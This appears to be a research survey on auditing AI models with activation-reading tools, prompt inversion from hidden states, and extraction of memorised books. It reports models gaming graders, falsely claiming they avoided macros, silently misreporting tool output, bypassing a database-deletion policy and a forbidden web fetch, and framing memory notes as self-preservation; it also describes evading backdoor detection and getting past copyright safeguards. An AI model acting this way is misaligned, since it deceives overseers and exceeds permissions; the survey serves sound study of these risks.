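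They first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. On some benchmarks, the NLA's output included the benchmark's name. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code, the measure flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

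The researchers treat those two transcripts, or 4%, as a rough noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation has to score far above 5% to be distinguishable from ordinary use.

In the second comparison, they steered the model by adding a vector at every layer. The vector was the difference between the model's activations for a prompt that said it was being tested and for a matched prompt, scaled to one-tenth the length of a typical activation in the middle of the model. These small additions accumulate from layer to layer. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they steered towards testing and fell when they steered away from it, even on two exams where the model never mentioned being tested.

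They also went back to transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, in which Anthropic had steered the model away from the idea that it was being tested during nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested even without steering. On the other three, both its measured awareness and its own remarks about being tested declined steadily as the steering grew stronger. The study reports the effect on awareness but not on misbehaviour, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6, like Sonnet 4.5, behaves worse when it is less aware.

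Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user's prompts on eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For instance, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The rewriting is the best of the three tests. Steering changes the activations directly, so a description that mentions testing might show only that the NLA can read the added vector. Evaluations also differ from real use in topic and format, and an NLA could be detecting those differences. Fewer of them remain when Claude rewrites a question but keeps the underlying task. However, the changes were uneven, and the rewrites may have removed words typical of exams, which the NLA could associate with testing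 whether or not the model did.

### Why the percentages are relative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript was arbitrary, and it has a large effect. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one description in 1,000, and that its mistakes are independent. With 50 descriptions per transcript, it would flag

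$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. With 100 descriptions the figure would be about 9.5%, although the model would be no more suspicious.

The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model mentioned it. A random sample of 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long could easily miss the sentence in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Even for tokens next to such a sentence, the descriptions often didn't mention testing. If the NLA can miss awareness that the model has just written down, it presumably also misses some that the model doesn't write down.

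The scores are therefore useful for comparing conditions, such as the original and rewritten versions of a prompt. They can't establish that a model was unaware it was being tested, or how much awareness affected its results.

A simpler method would be to show the model its own transcript and ask whether it came from a test. The researchers prefer the NLA because a model that rereads everything may work out the answer from clues it hadn't put together at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. A linear probe would also avoid both problems and need far less compute.

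### Reading individual incidents

Auditors can also use an NLA to examine a single strange response. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In a test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the model had to run code to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 told the user 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

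The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that it looked back at that answer when it replied. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report, not before it. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to mislead anyone. They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for 92 on the tool's result.

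In this case, the audit changed the explanation for the model's inaccurate report. The user was misinformed either way, but a developer would address overreliance on the model's own arithmetic differently from deliberate deception.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, found a more worrying case. In one transcript from its training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. NLA descriptions referred to a grader and described the false line as a way to mislead it, although the model never mentioned a grader in anything it wrote. Anyone reading the script could have seen that the line was false, but the NLA descriptions also suggested a possible motive.

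### From single cases to a pipeline

By the time of Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic had automated much of this reading, as it had already done for Claude Mythos 5. The process in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 begins with transcripts that its monitoring systems had flagged as concerning. A Claude-based investigator then reads NLA descriptions of the model's activations and looks for places where they conflict with its stated reasoning or contain something that it left out. Another Claude model sorts the findings into groups, and people review the result. There were six main groups:

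- The model treated its task as having a grader or a hidden test, and considered what the grader would want or would fail to check.
- It recognised that an action was destructive, or went beyond the request, at the moment it took it.
- It regarded the user, its instructions or the whole scenario as an attempt at manipulation, without always saying so.
- It recognised that facts it was giving were invented.
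- It treated writing notes to its memory files as a form of self-preservation.
- Before a destructive action, it assumed that the user had given consent when the user had not.

In one task from the first group, the model had to audit expenses. One receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model said it would include both charges and note the overlap. NLA descriptions at the same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap. Neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned a grader.

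A careful reader of this transcript would see that the model had failed to do what it said it would, and the NLA descriptions suggest why. If that explanation is right, it is valuable, because a habit of taking shortcuts that a grader won't notice could affect many other tasks. But NLA descriptions often get details wrong, and the system card reports no steering experiment or other independent check for this case.

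The sixth group is particularly hard to interpret. In Anthropic's example, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows from a live database. Just before the model used a workaround, NLA descriptions indicated that the user had approved, but no approval appears in the transcript. The model may have wrongly believed that it had permission. But NLAs also make false claims about a transcript's contents when they confabulate, so this evidence can't show whether the model or the NLA was mistaken.

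The self-preservation group seems less alarming than its name suggests. The descriptions used detached phrases that read more like labels for a kind of document than expressions of a wish to survive. Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour concerning in itself but plans to keep watching for it.

The six groups also don't show how common these problems are. The monitoring systems chose the transcripts because the behaviour in them looked bad, the investigator was told to find mismatches, and the system card gives no percentages. Running the same process on ordinary transcripts would show how often it finds a hidden grader where nothing has gone wrong. NLAs take too much compute to run on every transcript, so the pipeline relies on this selection. It can explain incidents that the monitors have already caught, but it will rarely find a problem that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour.

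Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot of Opus 5, and all the activations in the pipeline came from a snapshot that predated Anthropic's released model. Further training could have removed some of these habits or made them less visible. There is some evidence that at least one habit lasted. In a separate case, a nearly finished version used a command-line tool to fetch a web page, although its instructions forbade this, and didn't tell the user. NLA descriptions of that transcript included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest", and again mentioned a grader, although the transcript didn't come from training.

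Anthropic listed Opus 5's unspoken awareness of graders among its main findings but still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, based mostly on how the model behaved. The company used no white-box method to check for sandbagging. Instead, it had a language model read 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and 18 contained something at least slightly suspicious. In 16 of those, Opus 5 had found a way to game the test for points but decided not to use it. That is reassuring about gaming, but a model that imitated a weaker one, as Cedar did in the sandbagging game, could pass this kind of check.

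### Is awareness still underestimated?

Opus 5 mentioned being in a test less often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Critics of the company's system cards have argued that it underestimates evaluation awareness because so much of the evidence comes from what models write. AISI's tests of Opus 5 show how large the underestimate could be. The model raised the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs, and AISI attributes this mainly to using more realistic scenarios. Yet when AISI showed it real transcripts alongside synthetic imitations and asked which were real, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7.

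Opus 5's ability to tell tests from real use when asked doesn't mean that it noticed the difference unasked. But AISI says it can't be confident that the model will behave as well in real use as it did in the tests. The test results were otherwise very good. When AISI started the model partway through an attempt to undermine safety research, the model actively continued in 2 of 1,482 runs (about 0.1%), compared with 13.6% of runs for Mythos 5. AISI worked with the model's outputs and full written reasoning, so it can't tell whether awareness of being tested that the model didn't express explains any of that improvement.

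The critics' other objection is that Claude models do much of the evaluating. For Opus 5, variants of Opus 4.8 and Mythos ran the behavioural audit and Mythos 5 scored it. Opus 4.8 summarised about one and a half million training episodes. Mythos 5 also reviewed a draft of the alignment assessment and called it "honest and often self-critical". Models from one family have similar training and may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. (The review wasn't a rubber stamp. It pointed out that the draft had ignored how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and Anthropic made revisions.)

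For behavioural tests, a fairly simple remedy is to have other developers' models help conduct the conversations and judge them. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5 in a smaller version of its audit, using models from OpenAI and Google alongside its own. Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest risk score, slightly below GPT-5's.

It is harder to use a variety of models in the white-box pipeline. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so it may share that model's blind spots. A Claude investigator then judges which of the verbalizer's descriptions matter, and people review the findings only after Claude models have selected and summarised them.

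## Can the input be recovered from a model's hidden states or output probabilities?

Evaluators usually have to save a model's activations to check them for deception or evaluation awareness. Someone who obtains the saved activations may be able to reconstruct the text that produced them, and a model's output probabilities can also reveal its prompt. Researchers call both attacks model inversion, a term they first used for much simpler models.

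### From drug doses to prompts

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, start from an earlier attack on a model that suggested doses of the drug warfarin. The model used a patient's demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. The attacker knew the dose and everything else about the patient except one genetic marker, and tried each possible value $v$ for it:

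$$\hat{x}_1 = \arg\max_v \; \text{err}\big(y, f(v, x_2, \dots, x_t)\big)\; p(v)$$

Here $y$ is the known dose, $f$ is the model, err measures how well its prediction fits that dose, and $p(v)$ is how common variant $v$ is. The full formula has other factors, but they are the same for every $v$. Suppose the model predicts 5 mg for one variant and 3 mg for another. A patient whose dose is 3.1 mg probably has the second variant, unless it is very rare.

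A photograph has too many possible values to try them all, so Fredrikson and colleagues used gradients to search for the image that a facial recognition system would most confidently match to a given name. With the most vulnerable of three systems, skilled workers could use the resulting image to pick the person out of a line-up with close to 95% accuracy.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, class prompt recovery as a form of model inversion but distinguish it from inversion in facial recognition. In facial recognition each label belongs to one person, so the recovered image looks like that person's training photographs. A language model's prompt has no such link to its training data, and they aim to recover the prompt and filter out anything that comes from that data.

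### Working back from output probabilities

Many companies hide a model's system prompt from users, but any next-token probabilities the service returns depend on that prompt. Most of these probabilities are tiny and have no visible effect on the answer, but Morris and colleagues found that replacing one word with a synonym still changed them many tokens later.

"Language Model Inversion" trained a second, smaller model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities it produced. From the 32,000 probabilities that Llama-2 7B gave for a single next token, the smaller model recovered 27% of prompts exactly. Hiding the probabilities doesn't necessarily prevent this. Some services let users raise a chosen token's logit, and the smallest increase that makes the token the model's top choice shows the gap between its logit and the original top token's. An attacker can reconstruct the probabilities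 by repeating this for every token, although that takes many queries.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that most of those queries are unnecessary. Every logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final activation $h$, so for any token $i$ and a fixed reference token $r$,

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

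where $w_i$ is the unembedding vector for token $i$. Each difference gives one linear equation for $h$. If $h$ has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 suitable equations determine it, and the other probabilities add nothing. An attacker who doesn't know the unembedding vectors still gets $h$ up to a fixed linear transformation, which a trained inverter can learn to handle. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of probabilities needed from 100,277 to about 4,600.

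With such a compact representation, Nazir and colleagues could use the probabilities from many steps of the answer. Their method, PILS, relies on the fact that some parts of a prompt affect the output only later on. These are its exact recovery rates on Llama 2 Chat:

| Method | Prompts like the training ones | Code prompts | Prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
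| Morris and colleagues, one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Earlier method that reads only the answers' text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS, one step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's best result is the rise from 17% to 60% on code prompts. This comes from the extra steps, since PILS recovers only 3.2% with one step. The method performs much worse on the last dataset. On the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered at most 21.6% of the code prompts, perhaps because that model had more thorough post-training.

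Attackers who see only the text of an answer have less information. For this case, *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) has the target model generate text, reverses the order of the tokens and trains a new model to predict each token from those that follow it in the original text. Given a reversed answer, the new model predicts the prompt, starting from its last token. It needs only one answer and no probabilities, though a short final stage of training uses real prompts.

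A method for recovering prompts may return one that differs from the original but produces a similar answer. "Name France's capital" and "What is the capital of France?" could both lead to "Paris", and the user's wording can't be determined from that word alone. Any such prompt is useful to someone who wants to know which prompts lead to a harmful answer, but it isn't proof of what a particular user typed.

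Exact recovery from text alone is rare on more varied prompts. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tested earlier methods on eight sets of user prompts, and the best method recovered 4.28% of the prompts exactly. None of the methods recovered any system prompt exactly.

### Why activations identify the prompt

Activations, which this literature usually calls hidden states, reveal far more about the input than output probabilities do. This is not obvious, because several parts of a transformer discard information. For example, normalisation can map two different vectors to the same one, so two prompts might produce identical activations.

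Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, because it combines operations such as multiplication and exponentials. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single weight $\theta$, for example, the distance might be $(\theta - 3)^2$, which is zero only at 3, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly 3. The proof rules out a distance that is zero everywhere by constructing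 one set of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. The proof also shows that gradient descent can't move a whole region of possible weights into the set where different prompts produce the same activations.

The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer with smooth activation functions, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that the guarantee also doesn't cover clipping or low-precision updates during training. Nor does the theorem set a minimum distance between activations, and two that differed only in the hundredth decimal place would be useless to an attacker.

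The experiments are therefore more informative for practical purposes. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a match was 0.000001. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. In Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again with no matches. The tested prompts are still a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

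The result applies only to real sequences of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not strictly invertible, because arbitrary input vectors can share an output.

### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that lets an attacker recover the prompt from the model's weights and one layer's activations at every token. It works because each activation in a decoder-only model depends only on the current token and the ones before it. If the prompt begins "The river froze", the activation at "The" depends on that token alone, so the attacker runs the model on candidate tokens until "The" produces a match. They then try "The" followed by each candidate until "river" matches, and continue in this way to the end of the prompt.

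For 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 checks. Without the separate activations, the attacker would have to guess among 50,000^10, or about 10^47, whole sequences. According to the theorem, the last token's activation alone identifies the prompt, but the researchers don't offer an efficient way to recover it from that activation.

SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour.

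In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) study a variant of this search on the same model. They start with an arbitrary embedding vector and adjust it until the model's activation is close to the target. They then find the real tokens nearest to the vector and test them in order. Exact recovery of 10-token prompts rose from 66.9% to 97.5% when they increased the number of candidate tokens from 2,000 to 10,000.

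They credit the improvement to the wider window, but they also doubled the optimisation steps from 1,000 to 2,000. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and the original window, recovery was about 84%, so roughly half of the improvement seems to come from the extra steps. SIPIT reached 100% on a shared set of 100 prompts, better than either setting, and was far faster.

The slower method is useful for showing where errors occur. Most involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so the words a user would most want to hide are the least protected. An attacker can also check the result without seeing the original prompt, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the stolen ones. The mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude smaller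 for correct prompts than for incorrect ones.

### Length, noise, quantisation and larger models

Both teams measured accuracy only on prompts of 10 or 20 tokens. SIPIT's computation grows in proportion to prompt length, so a longer prompt adds little difficulty. Longer prompts are harder for a method that makes mistakes. If it recovers 97.5% of 10-token stretches correctly and errors are independent, it would recover a 100-token prompt correctly 0.975^10 ≈ 78% of the time. In practice the rate would be lower, because one wrong token changes every activation that the attacker computes after it.

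Studies disagree about whether longer prompts have less distinct activations. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the smallest distance between the activations of different prompts grew with prompt length and then levelled off. Von Strauss found that separation in Llama and Qwen models shrank as prompts got longer. However, he divides each distance by the number of tokens that differ, which can be higher for longer prompts, so his measure can fall even if the distances don't.

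SIPIT tolerates some noise. If the activations for the two most similar candidate tokens are 0.6 apart, an error of less than 0.3 still leaves the observed activation closest to the correct token's.

The effect of quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, depends on whether it is applied to a model's weights or its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions. SIPIT still recovered every 10-token prompt from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. This is unsurprising, since quantised weights can still produce finely graded activations, while 4 bits leave only 16 possible values for each number in an activation. Even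 if two prompts collide, an attacker might guess the right one by choosing the more plausible.

The largest model on which Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts is Llama-3.1-8B. They checked a 70-billion-parameter Llama only for collisions and found none. The method should work on larger models, since only the compute needed to run each candidate depends on model size, but this is an extrapolation.

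### Inversion as a way of interpreting activations

Evaluators usually know the prompt, but they can still use inversion to find out what an activation represents, by looking for *other* inputs that produce a similar one. *InversionView* (2024) trains a decoder to generate such inputs. If the inputs that produce nearly the same output from an attention head all mention Paris but otherwise differ, that output probably encodes the city but not the other details.

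Individual components can lose information in this way even though the last-token activation as a whole identifies the prompt. If the activation does identify the whole prompt, as the theorem implies, then in Casper and colleagues' sycophancy example it must contain anything the user said about politics, even if no probe can find it.

*InversionView* tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) is a more scalable version of the idea. It generates inputs whose activations are close to a target and analyses what those inputs have in common. Unlike linear probes and sparse autoencoders, it doesn't assume that concepts correspond to directions.

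De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, go beyond activations from real text. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take any direction $v$, such as a steering vector or an SAE feature, and write text that activates it. Reinforcement learning rewards each text $x$ by

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

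where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$. The score is highest when some token's activation points in almost the same direction as $v$. Anyone can check it by running the text through the original model, which isn't possible with an NLA's descriptions.

To test whether the texts were informative, a language model read eight of them and chose which of ten concepts a steering vector represented. It chose correctly for 95.8% of 334 vectors, compared with 92.8% for an NLA and 61.4% for the best matches in 10 million tokens of web text. On 119 vectors for personality traits and opinions, the new method and the NLA performed about equally well.

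It did less well on hidden triggers. The researchers installed backdoors by adding one direction that detects a trigger and another that produces the response. When the detecting direction was the input, 69% of the generated texts named the trigger if it was a topic such as Norway or violins, but none did if it was a three-digit code. A malicious developer could therefore avoid this kind of detection by choosing a meaningless code. The 69% figure applies only if the auditor knows whether to use the direction or its opposite. An auditor who didn't know would have to try both, and the rate across both was 35%.

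Running the generated text through the model confirms that the text activates the direction, but doesn't show what the direction means. The reader still has to work out what the examples have in common, and generated examples are less varied than those from real text. Some internal states can't be matched exactly by any text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, almost surely, no real prompt would produce a steered model's activations without steering. Generated text can at best approximate these activations, and how closely it does so has to be tested.

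### Stored activations and training data

Recovering an input does not show what was in a model's training data. A tenth of the GPT-2 test prompts were random sequences of tokens, which were almost certainly not in its training data, and SIPIT recovered those perfectly too. Similarly, an NLA quoting a document in the context does not show that the model was trained on that document. To show that a model has memorised a passage, a researcher has to extract it from the weights without including it in the prompt.

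The distinction between weights and activations matters in law. Nikolaou and colleagues cite Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued that a model's weights are not personal data because training turns text into abstract representations. That argument does not cover the activations from a user's conversation, which can contain everything the user wrote. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who stores or transmits these activations should have the same legal obligations as they would for the text.

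It seems that the input can be recovered from activations saved at every token, at least if an attacker could get the model's weights. Activations often leave the machine that computed them, for example when a model is split between a user's device and a server. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) notes that safety audits based on internal patterns also expose activations. An evaluator who saves activations from real conversations to train a probe is keeping a copy of those conversations. If the evaluator needs only the probe's scores, deleting the activations is safer.

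Adding noise to activations before storing them can make the input harder to recover, but it is hard to do this without ruining the activations for other uses. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested 1,536 ways of distributing random noise across an activation's directions. None preserved both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy against an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed. One strong setting cut recovery of GPT-2 prompts from 94% to zero, but it sacrificed usefulness for privacy.

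Bell also shows that a defence can easily look better than it is. On Mistral-7B, he concentrated the noise in a few directions. An attacker who looked for the nearest activation among 500 prompts then found the right prompt only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other noise that disrupted the model's predictions by a similar amount. An attacker who knew which directions were noisy and gave them less weight found the right prompt every time.

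## What do a model's weights reveal about its training data?

Deleting saved activations protects what users typed, but not the training data, because traces of that text remain in the weights. A model has **memorised** a passage if its weights encode that particular passage, and not only general patterns such as grammar or common facts. **Extraction** means getting the model to reproduce a memorised passage. Some memorised passages can't be extracted reliably with any prompt, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the passage is absent from the weights.

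### Measuring extraction

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could reproduce passages from its training data. In 2023 they tested prompts of 50 to 500 tokens and found that longer prompts and larger models both produced more memorised text. The same year, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a collection of likely training data.

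The standard test is **discoverable extraction**. An evaluator takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The evaluator normally uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so each passage either passes or fails.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, misses some memorised text. In one of their examples, the language model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row, then second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. When tokens were instead drawn at random according to their probabilities, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

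**Probabilistic extraction** measures that chance directly. For a prompt of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $k$ tokens, it is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}), \qquad P(\text{at least once in } n \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

The evaluator already has the text, so one pass through the model gives every probability in the product.

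Suppose the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.98. The chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, and the chance of at least one exact copy in five attempts is about 0.90. If the probability is 0.5 per token, which is still a good prediction, the chance per attempt is below one in a quadrillion.

An exact match of 50 tokens is strong evidence of memorisation when the text is distinctive. A model that writes good English can guess many words of an unfamiliar novel, but it will soon reach a name or an odd turn of phrase it cannot predict. A few of these make its chance of reproducing the whole passage tiny. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the field's usual minimum.

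Counting only exact matches also misses copies with trivial differences. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Counting two nearly identical versions as well raised this to 35.8%. For OLMo 2 32B, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

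### When is a match evidence of memory?

The arithmetic for distinctive text doesn't apply to text that is easy to predict, such as a standard copyright notice, or to text that the prompt reveals. A chatbot given the first line of a novel and told to repeat it will do so whether or not the novel was in its training data.

Subtler versions of this problem appear in published research. One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treats success as evidence of memorisation. It succeeds for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that it also succeeds with Llama 2 13B for a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised Gretzky's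 line, although the model may well have done so.

Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen. If $N$ unseen passages have scores $W_1, \dots, W_N$, the p-value for a suspect passage $s$ is

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}|}{N + 1}$$

For example, if 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the suspect one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. An evaluator who claims memorisation only when the p-value is 1% or lower will do so wrongly for at most 1% of unseen passages, provided that these are comparable to the suspect one. Prompts that reveal the text raise the scores of both suspect and unseen passages, so they no longer produce false claims.

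On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token continuations from its training data and about 1.8% of those from comparable unseen text. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably the result of good prediction rather than memorisation.

Llama 3.1 70B gave 50-token passages from unseen books such low probabilities that the thresholds for claiming memorisation fell between 10^-27 and 10^-21. A passage with a probability of 0.5 per token would easily exceed these thresholds, although nobody would ever see the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen books and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

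These thresholds aren't safe to reuse elsewhere. In an earlier control experiment on a different unseen book, with longer prompts, one passage in about 62,000 reached a probability of around 10^-16 and would have been a false positive under the new thresholds.

### Books in open-weight models

That control comes from the most detailed study of memorised books so far, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025). They tested 200 books on 14 models. For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the remaining 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. No text original to the unseen books reached that threshold.

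Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, with some striking exceptions. The table shows the share of each of two books that fell within continuations the model would generate with at least a given probability. The developers had trained all three models on Books3, a pirated collection that includes both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
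|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The amount a model memorises can vary widely between books, which an average would hide. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

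Model size doesn't fully explain the differences in how much text can be extracted. For *The Alchemist*, 49.1% of the text was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B. It isn't public whether the last two were trained on Books3. Prompt length also matters. Increasing it from 50 to 800 tokens raised the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, so a low figure may be due as much to the test as to the model.

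Extraction also can't show which copy of a text a model learned from. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages from a book in Books3. These were famous quotations that appear all over the internet, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

In copyright disputes, this kind of evidence concerns a particular book in a particular model. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised most of a novel may itself count as a copy of it under US law. They also think class actions are a poor fit because memorisation varies between books, so a finding about J.K. Rowling's book may not hold for another author's.

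### Books in commercial models

Developers of commercial models train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether this was enough on four models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. These are the largest shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered:

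| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed from model to model, so the results don't rank the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984* and two out-of-copyright books, but most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. The method failed, as it should, on a novel published after the models were trained. Recovering *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120. The researchers chose the settings that recovered the most text from each model, but they don't claim that this is the most that could be recovered. All four models are old, and the results don't show what current ones would do.

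*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that fine-tuned commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper disputes the figure. It counts any match of five or more words, anywhere in the book, across generated text roughly 100 times as long as the book. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages. The researchers discounted phrases of five or more words that appeared in both the summary and the passage, but a summary can reveal a good deal about a passage without repeating five words in a row. The paper doesn't test the measure on unseen books, which would show how high it could go without any memorisation.

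This criticism seems right about the percentage, but it doesn't apply to the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words and which Cooper accepts as real extraction. Cooper also co-wrote the studies of open-weight and commercial models, so this is also a dispute between rival measures. Fine-tuning very plausibly uncovers memorised text, since earlier researchers had recovered *New York Times* passages from ChatGPT that way.

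Courts have only begun to deal with such evidence. According to Ahmed and colleagues, two US courts had ruled by January 2026 that training can be fair use, and both noted that the authors who sued hadn't shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. A German court had found that both memorised text inside a model and the model's outputs can infringe copyright, but that ruling was under appeal. Extraction rates don't measure whether an extracted copy would replace sales of the book.

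### How much can a model store?

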